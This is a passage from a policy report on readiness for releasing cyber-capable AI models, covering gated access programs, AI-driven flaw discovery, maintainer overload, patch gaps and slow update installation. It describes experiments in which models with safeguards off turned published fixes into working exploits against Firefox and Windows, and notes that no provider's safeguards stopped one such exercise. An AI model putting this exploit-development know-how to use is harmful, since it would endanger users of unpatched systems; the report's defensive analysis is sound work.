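CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's approach as more open than Anthropic's, though still gated. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks before it previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it did not expect the new version to be much more capable, so members of its program mainly got permission to do more. Members of Anthropic's Glasswing got a model that nobody else could use, which is closer to what defenders need before an open release.

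### How the companies watch members

Both companies check applicants and monitor those they admit. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. An organization that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Security firms need separate approval to use the model for clients, and for now those clients may not use it directly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

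OpenAI relies on similar checks and on legal attestations about how members will use the models. Since September 1, it has also required individual members to protect their accounts with a hardware key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### What carries over to published weights

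An open-weight developer can use nearly all these controls before publication if it first runs the model as a hosted service. Once it publishes the weights, every tier, ban and user limit stops working. Anthropic could open Fable 5 to the public because its safeguards remained in place. Users of published weights can remove the safeguards, so the public would go in one day from restricted use to more freedom than Anthropic's Specialized members have.

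The monitored public stage shows how people misuse the model while the safeguards are working, which probably understates how they will misuse it without those safeguards. The developer may therefore underestimate the risk. It would learn more about the worst case by also studying what vetted testers can do with the safeguards off.

After a model is released, defenders benefit only from the work they have finished, such as patched software and tools for detecting attacks. Giving many organizations early access does little good if repairs lag behind. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that only 9.8% of the flaws Anthropic claimed to have found had reached a maintainer five months into Glasswing.

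Members of an open-weight scheme also need to know when the weights will be released, or what evidence will trigger the release. Glasswing members had less need of a date because Anthropic wasn't going to publish Mythos Preview's weights. But defenders' head start can end sooner than expected if another company builds a comparable model. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. If its researchers were right about GLM-5.3, the first one arrived in less than three months.

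### Who gets left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, including its new ones, or at most one for every thousand that Anthropic estimated would need access.

There is a good reason to start with a small group: the total risk of misuse or theft rises quickly as members join, even when each newcomer is very trustworthy. If each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing its access or losing it to a thief, the chance that this happens at least once among *n* members is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 5% for 50 members, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, and real members would differ widely.

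Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented among the first Glasswing members, and it chose many of the June members from those industries. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, listed 14 countries in the expansion. All but India were rich, and none was in Africa or Latin America. In India, only a small number of unnamed organizations got access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

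Some of the exclusions follow from the security rules. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several reasons for rejecting an organization, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organization to hand over access. A power company in a country with weak courts might be rejected for this reason even if it badly needs help. Anthropic and the US government also jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access, which may deter foreign operators of sensitive systems from applying.

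Paperwork may do more than the risk they pose to keep small utilities and hospitals from getting access. To get Red Team Access, an organization with its own testers must document its security program and the testers' qualifications. Many small operators have no testers. Anthropic recommends Defense Access, the lowest tier, for most operators of critical infrastructure, and it aims to decide those applications within two days. This makes the tier fairly easy to join, but Anthropic opened it for Mythos-class models six months after Glasswing began. Applicants also need staff who know what to do with the results.

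In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The program prioritizes water systems, electric grids, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Its pilot with MS-ISAC, an organization that helps US state and local bodies defend their networks, is meant to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders. A week later, OpenAI approved every verified US government entity, including local and tribal ones, for Daybreak Blue at half price.

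The offer is less generous than the $1 billion figure suggests, because the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. A water utility cannot use it to replace an old control system. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees applicants neither funding nor access to a model, and the program began in the United States, with partner countries to follow. The timing was also poor. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that OpenAI announced the program on the day it shipped GPT-6 Astra, a model it classifies as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under a readiness condition, such help would have to arrive months before a model like that, because a utility needs time to train its staff.

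By May, some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Access to a better model may help them write patches, but someone still has to check the work. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source projects. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, in which experts check the model's findings and prepare patches before a maintainer reviews them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program includes 65 projects. It seems better suited to overloaded volunteers than access alone, though it uses a lot of expert time for each project.

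### Whether early access favors large firms

Nolan (2026), reporting on the launch for Fortune, described Glasswing's first members as "Big Tech and cybersecurity firms". Critics could therefore argue that early access strengthens companies that are already powerful. These companies can secure their products sooner than smaller rivals and gain experience with a model that others can't use. The AI developer also benefits, because credits bring in future customers. Thinking Machines has a related worry that closed models in general will concentrate expertise in a few laboratories.

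The argument for starting with large firms is that they maintain software everyone else depends on. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the clinic has never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic argues that repairs by its first partners reduce the risk for billions of people, and it estimated that for most of the June members, a major attack on that one organization could affect more than 100 million people. If a developer can safely admit only 50 organizations, it makes sense to begin with those whose repairs reach the most users.

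Giving selected defenders early access is a good way to protect shared software. It helps much less with a hospital's own network, where the danger may be a badly configured server that no outside vendor will fix. It also does little for a small software company whose larger competitor got the model first. Products that use the model but return only patches or alerts can help both, because the developer doesn't have to trust each customer with the model itself. An open-weight developer could offer such a product before it releases the weights.

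Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticized Anthropic for withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic has good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could do that and still name the project's members. It did not name the organizations it added in June, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it chose the most exposed ones. In April it had suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best placed to run this work, but in October it was still running admissions itself.

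## Finding and fixing software flaws before release

Early access protects the public only if defenders use a model's findings to fix software. Someone has to discover a possible flaw, confirm it is real, rate how serious it is and report it privately to the maintainer. The maintainer then writes a fix, has others review it and releases an update. AI has made discovery much faster and does some of the confirmation, but most of the later work still depends on people. The number of flaws found can therefore grow for months while the software people use remains about as vulnerable as before.

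### What AI has sped up

For several years Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got little out of using AI to look for flaws. Models such as GPT-4 read the code and listed suspected flaws, but too many were false to be worth checking. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that this changed because newer models can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Mozilla's system points a model at one file, tells it that the file contains a bug and asks for a test case that triggers it. The model writes and runs tests, and the system drops any suspected flaw it can't reproduce. Many copies of the model work on different files at the same time.

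A test that crashes a program confirms a bug, but someone still has to judge how much harm an attacker could do with it. Mozilla saves time by assuming that certain kinds of crash are exploitable, without building an exploit to check. Claude tends to overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

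Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers and passes others to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, rate it and write it up for the maintainer. The firms can't keep pace. By October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Keeping reports private is also difficult. The research firm Calif found critical flaws in PHP in October and in Java in November. Both leaked early, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported, and the maintainers had to rush out fixes.

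Models can also write fixes, sometimes quickly. *SoK* (2026) analyzes DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025, in which teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch.

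DARPA's published results give higher figures, 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. These higher percentages are consistent with a total of 63 challenges, the number given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in Java, but for none of the six in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software.

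Patches must meet a higher standard to satisfy maintainers than to succeed in a contest. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he describes 45 flaw reports that Anthropic sent him in November, many with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Reviewing patches also takes time. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). These customers get the patch sooner but take on the risk that it is faulty.

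### Found, reported and fixed

Repairs go fastest when the organization that finds the flaws also owns the code. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Including flaws found by other means, Mozilla fixed 423 that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Few of these flaws alone would have let an attacker take over a computer, because Firefox isolates web pages and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to escape that isolation.

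Companies that use Anthropic's scanning tool on their own code have moved quickly as well. They patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, as Anthropic reported in May. Anthropic's search of open-source software has gone much more slowly, because volunteers have to fix what Anthropic finds. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
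|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The rows cover two routes for reporting flaws to maintainers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, sometimes because maintainers asked for that. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers through the review firms. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that maintainers would decline to fix, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. Of the flaws that reached a maintainer, 12% had been fixed.

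VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, based on the findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That is probably too low, since VulnCheck's own search of public records found 442 cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, though some of those may come from other work. Repair is slow even by the higher figure on Anthropic's dashboard. Between early September and November 2, the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000, while the number of fixes on the dashboard grew by 208.

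OpenAI has published larger numbers than Anthropic. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30 million code changes since March, and that human reviewers have marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. Automated checks count more than 500,000 as fixed. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because a tool that scans each change can catch a mistake before it reaches a user. Judging how much safer the software has become would also require knowing how many of the findings were serious and how many remain open.

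### The load on maintainers

In early 2026, maintainers complained mainly about false reports, telling OpenAI that they received too many low-quality ones and needed fewer false alarms. By the autumn, the problem had become the number of accurate reports. Stenberg writes that invented flaws have practically disappeared from curl's reports since the spring, but that the maintainers can barely keep up with the accurate ones. The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI.

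Most of what Anthropic sent Stenberg in November was accurate but unimportant. Of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Sorting the reports took several maintainers several days. Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

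The reports came through OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. It sends findings straight to projects that sign up. Skipping the human review removes one bottleneck, but maintainers then have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Curl seemed to be such a project, but the volume was still a problem.

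To protect themselves, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since October 26 they have also asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. A developer preparing to release an open-weight model can't assume that maintainers will be available when it finishes searching for flaws, or that they will keep its reports secret.

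More money would help if it paid experienced people to judge reports and review fixes, since they are in short supply. Credits for AI models instead fund more searching. Companies that rely on free software don't seem eager to pay for these reviewers. During the July pause, only curl's paying customers could still count on help with security problems, yet no company signed up. Programs that pay outsiders to find flaws are also struggling, according to the Atlantic Council.

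The burden on maintainers would grow if every AI developer ran its own search for flaws before each release, because maintainers would receive several reports of the same flaws. Developers could spare them much of this work by pooling their findings and removing duplicates before reporting them, and by paying engineers to write the fixes, as OpenAI and Trail of Bits do in Patch the Planet.

### Whether the flaws can run out

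In May 2014 Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing 40 serious flaws makes an attacker's search much harder if the program contains 50, but hardly matters if it contains 50,000, because the attacker can easily find another. That August the security specialist Dan Geer proposed in a speech that the US government buy up flaws at ten times the going price and publish them, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse.

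Researchers later tried to answer this by measuring how often two people independently discover the same flaw, which should happen often if flaws are sparse. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits for the research organization RAND and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris examined over 4,300 reported flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. The estimates differ partly because RAND's exploits came from specialists who had kept them secret, so the underlying flaws were probably harder to find.

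For a readiness condition, this overlap matters more than the total number of flaws. Suppose a program has 50,000 flaws but a model keeps finding the same 500. Fixing those 500 protects users from attackers who have only that model. If the model instead finds a different 500 on every run, defenders who fix the first batch gain little. A high overlap also makes secrecy less useful, since attackers will soon find whatever defenders have found but not yet fixed.

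Several observations from 2026 suggest that AI searches overlap. Hackaday reported that the maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers, have seen several cases where a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, over a fifth of its entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings, so the count doesn't support VulnCheck's conclusion that other people had found the flaws first. The duplicates are better evidence that Claude models find the same flaws repeatedly, although two reports from a single search can also describe one flaw.

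A stronger model can find new flaws even when runs of similar models overlap. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 when it got Mythos Preview, which led to more than ten times as many fixes. Some of the increase may come from Mozilla's better search system. Even so, fixing everything that Opus 4.6 could find would have left Firefox badly unprepared for Mythos Preview. Defenders need to search with the model that the developer intends to publish, or with a stronger one.

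There is little sign so far that undiscovered flaws are running out. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, a record that it attributed to AI searches, according to Hackaday. It fixed nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 in an average month of 2025. Mozilla said in May that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. Programs also change constantly, which introduces new flaws while people are fixing old ones. Mozilla plans to have models check each change before it becomes part of the browser, which should reduce the number of new flaws.

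Serious flaws may be much rarer than minor ones. The curl project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, but the high-severity flaw it fixed in October was its first since 2023. Curl may be unusual, because people have worked on its security for years. Searches can also miss serious flaws. People had been examining curl with AI for months before someone reported the October flaw.

Even if flaws are dense, maintainers can make whole groups of them useless. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the templates from which the browser builds its internal objects. Mozilla changed the design to lock those templates by default, rather than fixing each case separately. It later saw in the logs of its AI searches that the models had tried this route many times and failed. Such changes also protect against undiscovered flaws, so defenders with early access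 should spend part of their time on redesign.

### What a developer could measure before release

The most direct measure is the share of serious flaws found by the developer's own model that maintainers have fixed. That share depends on which flaws the developer counts. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 75 high- or critical-severity flaws from Anthropic's open-source search. That was 14% of the 530 Anthropic had reported to them, about 6% of the 1,357 it had either reported or was preparing to report, and about 2% of the nearly 3,900 it expected to confirm among its findings. The largest count is the best guide to what attackers could find, because an attacker with the model doesn't have to wait for anyone to review the flaws.

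A developer could improve its score by searching less, since a brief search finds few flaws, which maintainers can soon fix. It would therefore have to state which programs it searched and how much computing it used. Those programs should include the software whose failure would hurt the most people, and the search should use a version of the model without safeguards, as attackers would. Someone other than the developer should rate the severity of the flaws, because the model would rate too many minor flaws as serious and a developer in a hurry has a reason to rate flaws too low.

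After the fixes, a second team could search the same programs again with the same model. If it finds mostly known flaws, the first search was fairly thorough. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, by a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

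Suppose the first search finds 100 serious flaws and the second finds 80, including 40 of the first 100. The second search found 40% of the first search's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are 200 in total. The two searches together found 140, so about 60 remain undiscovered. In practice, the number remaining would probably be higher, because two runs of one model tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. The resulting overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. Using a different model for the second search would reduce this error.

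Organizers can also test a search by planting flaws in the code, as DARPA's contest did, because they then know exactly which of those flaws the search missed. The code would need to be private, given the memorization that Irregular found.

Outsiders also need some way to verify the results without seeing a list of unfixed flaws. Anthropic already makes this partly possible by publishing a hash of each finding's details when it adds the finding to its ledger, then revealing the details when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then confirm that the record hasn't changed. But the hashes can't show that the ledger is complete, and on November 2 it held only 7,349 of the 37,966 possible flaws. An auditor with confidential access would have to check the rest.

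The developer should count a flaw as fixed only once the fix is in a released update. A maintainer may accept a report long before finishing the fix, and users can't install a finished fix until it is released. The security company SRLabs makes a similar point about Anthropic's earlier searches.

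## Getting fixes installed, and systems that cannot be patched

A software update protects only the people who install it. It can raise the risk for everyone else for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw it fixes. Security specialists use the term "N-day" for a flaw that is publicly known but still present on many machines.

Fixes for Firefox are visible in the browser's public source code before Mozilla ships them. Users are exposed during this patch gap, and they remain exposed until they install the update. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private and publishes its fixes as finished updates, so Windows users are mainly exposed between an update's release and its installation. Both groups used to have some protection because few people could turn a fix into an exploit, and doing so took a long time. In a 2020 analysis by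 the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

### Two experiments with published fixes

That figure comes from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI models have removed this protection. The researchers gave six of Anthropic's models 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. The median patch gap for these fixes was 19 days.

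Each model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the flaw. The model first had to crash the old engine without crashing the fixed one, to show that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a file the engine wasn't allowed to reach.

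Claude Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. If someone had started the model when that first fix became public, the exploit would have been ready about 18 days before the update. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes but only two exploits.

The researchers also tested the models on 21 Windows flaws, giving them only the compiled programs, an automated reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short notices. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows. With eight of those, it also gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. No other model achieved full control. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview used 13 of those to crash Windows. Organizations that use these ratings to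 decide which updates can wait may therefore be postponing the wrong ones.

These results don't mean that anyone could have attacked Firefox users within an hour, because the researchers ran the JavaScript engine by itself and the exploits did not have to get past the browser's other defenses. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. The models' safeguards were also off, and a criminal would still have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

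In October 2026, Ament and colleagues tested the whole browser for Epoch AI, using the open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model's task was to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out for itself which changes mattered (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*).

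GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using about $1,000 of computing per version. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

The $1,000 is only the cost of an attack once everything is set up. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. The team's attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. In Hacktron's PHP test, GLM-5.3 could run the exploit on its own machine but not against the remote target, even after more than 20 hours.

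Still, the Firefox result creates a problem for any readiness condition. If defenders use an unreleased model to find thousands of flaws, their fixes become public while attackers already have GLM-5.3. Withholding the new model doesn't protect against this. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, move them from test versions to ordinary users faster, and avoid publishing fixes together if attackers could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than a week. Volunteer projects that review their code in public would also find it hard to keep fixes private.

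### How quickly organizations install updates

Much of the software in companies and public bodies does not update itself the way browsers do. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organizations, tracks how they handle vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as already being used by attackers. Organizations have the most reason to fix these flaws, but in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, as CyberScoop reported.

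The security company Qualys, which supplied data for Verizon's report, counts each flaw on each machine separately. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

Organizations still took a median of nine days to close a case after detecting it, and they closed more cases than in any earlier year. But the total number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. Abbasi concludes that manual patching cannot catch up, however many staff are added. Qualys promotes automated repair, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the growth in the backlog is hard to dispute.

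These figures probably overstate how prepared the world is. They come from organizations that keep records of their security flaws, which a small clinic may not do. The 28 days also start when CISA lists a flaw, which may be some time after the fix came out.

EY Austria and risikomonitor.com surveyed websites after the PHP flaws of October 2026, known as PHP2Shell. The vulnerable Austrian sites often belonged to smaller organizations such as hotels, shops, transport firms and restaurants, and some belonged to doctors' practices, according to Heute's *Tausende Websites in Österreich mit großen PHP-Lücken* (2026). When the surveyors checked again at the end of October, owners had updated 18.1% of the Austrian sites that could still be checked, compared with only 5.8% in Germany and around 38% to 40% in Lithuania, Cyprus and Malta.

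### How soon attacks begin

Attackers can be much faster than this:

| Flaw | Year | First sign of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Windows flaw used by the WannaCry worm | 2017 | Attack 59 days after the fix |
| Citrix Bleed | 2023 | Public exploit after about two weeks |
| Langflow, a tool for building AI agents | 2026 | Attack 20 hours after disclosure |
| Marimo | 2026 | Attack 9 hours 41 minutes after disclosure |
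| PHP2Shell | 2026 | Attempts four days before the fix |

Xiao and colleagues describe the two older cases, and Digital Today describes the Langflow and Marimo cases. Digital Today also notes that Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, describes attacks that occurred before organizations installed patches. All five cases are well known, so they don't show how soon attackers exploit a typical flaw.

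The PHP2Shell flaw shows why an early attack may do little harm. Attackers first tried to exploit it on October 17, and mass attempts began soon after the fix came out on October 21 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The security firm Dream found 25 compromised firewalls and management servers, three of them in networks apparently linked to the US government. The Russian security company Kaspersky said attackers had picked out only 240 targets among about 19,000 devices, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026).

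Attackers struggled because the exploit has to be adapted to each server's setup, and this kept many unpatched servers safe. If a developer publishes an open-weight model that can adapt the exploit as well as the hosted models in Hacktron's test did, millions of those servers may no longer be safe.

### The expected wave of updates

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organizations in 2026 to prepare for a "patch wave". Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expected skilled people with AI tools to find many hidden flaws in quick succession, forcing companies and governments to update their systems fast, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He blamed technical debt, the maintenance and redesign that software makers have put off for years. Computer Weekly reported that he expected a "forced correction" across both open-source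 and commercial software.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, said organizations could no longer safely assume that attackers would be many months behind the best AI models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

PHP administrators soon faced several fixes in quick succession. On October 26, five days after the first fix, they needed another update because of a flaw in Brotli, a compression library. The next set of critical fixes was due on November 19, when more than half of the servers exposed to PHP2Shell still lacked the October fix, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

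A readiness condition would deliberately cause a wave of fixes like this, since defenders would search as much software as possible before the model's release. The developer could agree on a patch calendar with the main vendors so that a hospital doesn't have to update its browsers, servers and firewalls in the same week. Delaying fixes to bundle them is risky, however, because other people may find the same flaws in the meantime.

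### Why installation slows down

Suppose that every 30 days, half of the machines that still lack an update install it. Then 50% are still exposed after 30 days, 25% after 60 and 12.5% after 90. The share falls to 10% after about 100 days, which is the installation time in the earlier shortfall example, and to about 1% after 200 days.

Real installation doesn't go like this, because some machines never get the update. If *r* is the share of machines that never will, and half of the others update every *h* days, the share exposed after *t* days is

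*E*(*t*) = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The table uses an *h* of 30 days and compares an *r* of zero with Qualys's 9%:

| Days after the update | Exposed if everyone eventually updates | Exposed if 9% never do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 55% |
| 60 | 25% | 32% |
| 90 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 180 | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| 360 | 0.02% | 9.0% |

If 9% of cases stay open in the long run, it takes about 195 days instead of 100 to get down to 10% open. The organizations in Qualys's data were faster. Their figures, 35% open at day 28 and 9% in the long run, fit an *h* of 15 or 16 days. At that pace, 80% of cases are fixed after about 47 days and 90% after about 100, so going from 80% to 90% takes longer than reaching 80%.

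Installation would slow down even if every machine could eventually update, because the quickest owners update first. The security company Censys scans the internet for PHP servers and publishes the counts in its *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Administrators updated roughly 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the release, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By October 26 the daily number had fallen to about 346,000, the German magazine IT-Administrator reported. The number of vulnerable services then fell from 32.4 million that day to 29.6 million on October 30 (Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

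The newest systems updated fastest. On October 26, nearly 75% of the services on PHP 8.5, the latest branch, had the fix, compared with about 64% on PHP 8.4 and just under half on 8.2 and 8.3. Administrators who installed a recent version probably have a routine for updating it, and a server on an old version often has nobody maintaining it.

Censys's counts have large errors in both directions. They rely on the version number that a server reports, and some Linux distributors patch PHP without changing that number, so some services counted as vulnerable are safe. The counts also miss vulnerable services that hide their version, and 57% of all services hid it on October 26, rising to 61% by October 30. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) noted that many administrators had turned off version reporting to avoid helping attackers.

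Sites that hide their version could easily mislead a certifier. In the Austrian survey, the number of visibly vulnerable sites fell 38%, from 46,182 to 28,622, but the surveyors could confirm an update on only 6,322 sites. They could no longer see the version of the other 11,238, perhaps because those sites were offline or had begun to hide it. A certifier who looked only at the total drop would have counted almost three times as many repairs as the survey confirmed.

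### Machines that will not get a patch

Most of the PHP services that remain vulnerable run unsupported versions. About 24 million of the 43 million services that reported a version were running PHP 8.1 or older, which the PHP Foundation no longer maintains. Tom's Hardware puts the unsupported share higher, at 73% of installations. Because the flaws were so serious, the foundation wrote fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but only as source code that administrators have to build themselves. It planned no fixes for older versions such as 5.6.40, which dates from 2019 and still appeared about 1.6 million times. Administrators could have installed a finished update on only about 8.8 million of the 32.4 million vulnerable services.

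In the EY survey, 81% of the servers in Europe that remained vulnerable ran unsupported versions, which had gone an average of 4.7 years without security updates. For almost one site in five, the gap was more than seven years.

Operators of industrial controllers and medical devices may be unable to patch them even when they maintain them carefully. Xiao and colleagues note that such devices often have fixed maintenance periods, firmware that only the manufacturer can change, or a guarantee that they will keep running. A factory may be able to stop a controller only during a planned shutdown, and a hospital can't rewrite the software in an infusion pump. Internet scans miss devices on private networks, so the number of these devices is much less certain than the number of old web servers.

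Home routers often have no administrator. Sanabria, a security specialist, says a 12-year-old D-Link router may well contain PHP, as do storage devices and many office appliances with a settings web page. Most owners wouldn't know this. He considers these devices low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them, and he would patch public websites first.

### Alternatives to patching

The owner of a machine that can't be patched can still make it harder to attack. The speeds below are rough estimates:

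| Measure | Speed | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking it offline | Minutes to hours | The service stops | None from outside, until it returns |
| Isolating it from the internet | Hours to weeks | Staff time, less convenient remote work | Attackers already inside the network |
| Filtering its traffic | Hours to days | A filtering service, some blocked customers | Attacks the filter doesn't recognize |
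| Adapting a fix to the old version | Days to weeks | A programmer or paid long-term support | The next flaw |
| Replacing it | Months to years | New equipment or rewritten software | Flaws in the replacement |

During the PHP emergency, the NCSC advised organizations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. Going offline is reasonable for a website that people can do without for a few days, but a hospital can't switch off its ventilators while it waits for a manufacturer to write a patch.

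Isolation is usually the best option for equipment that has to keep running. Palo Alto Networks made the firewalls that Dream found compromised, and it confirmed attacks on management pages that were open to the internet. It told customers to allow access only from trusted internal addresses. An owner who had already done this would probably have been safe from these attacks even without the patch.

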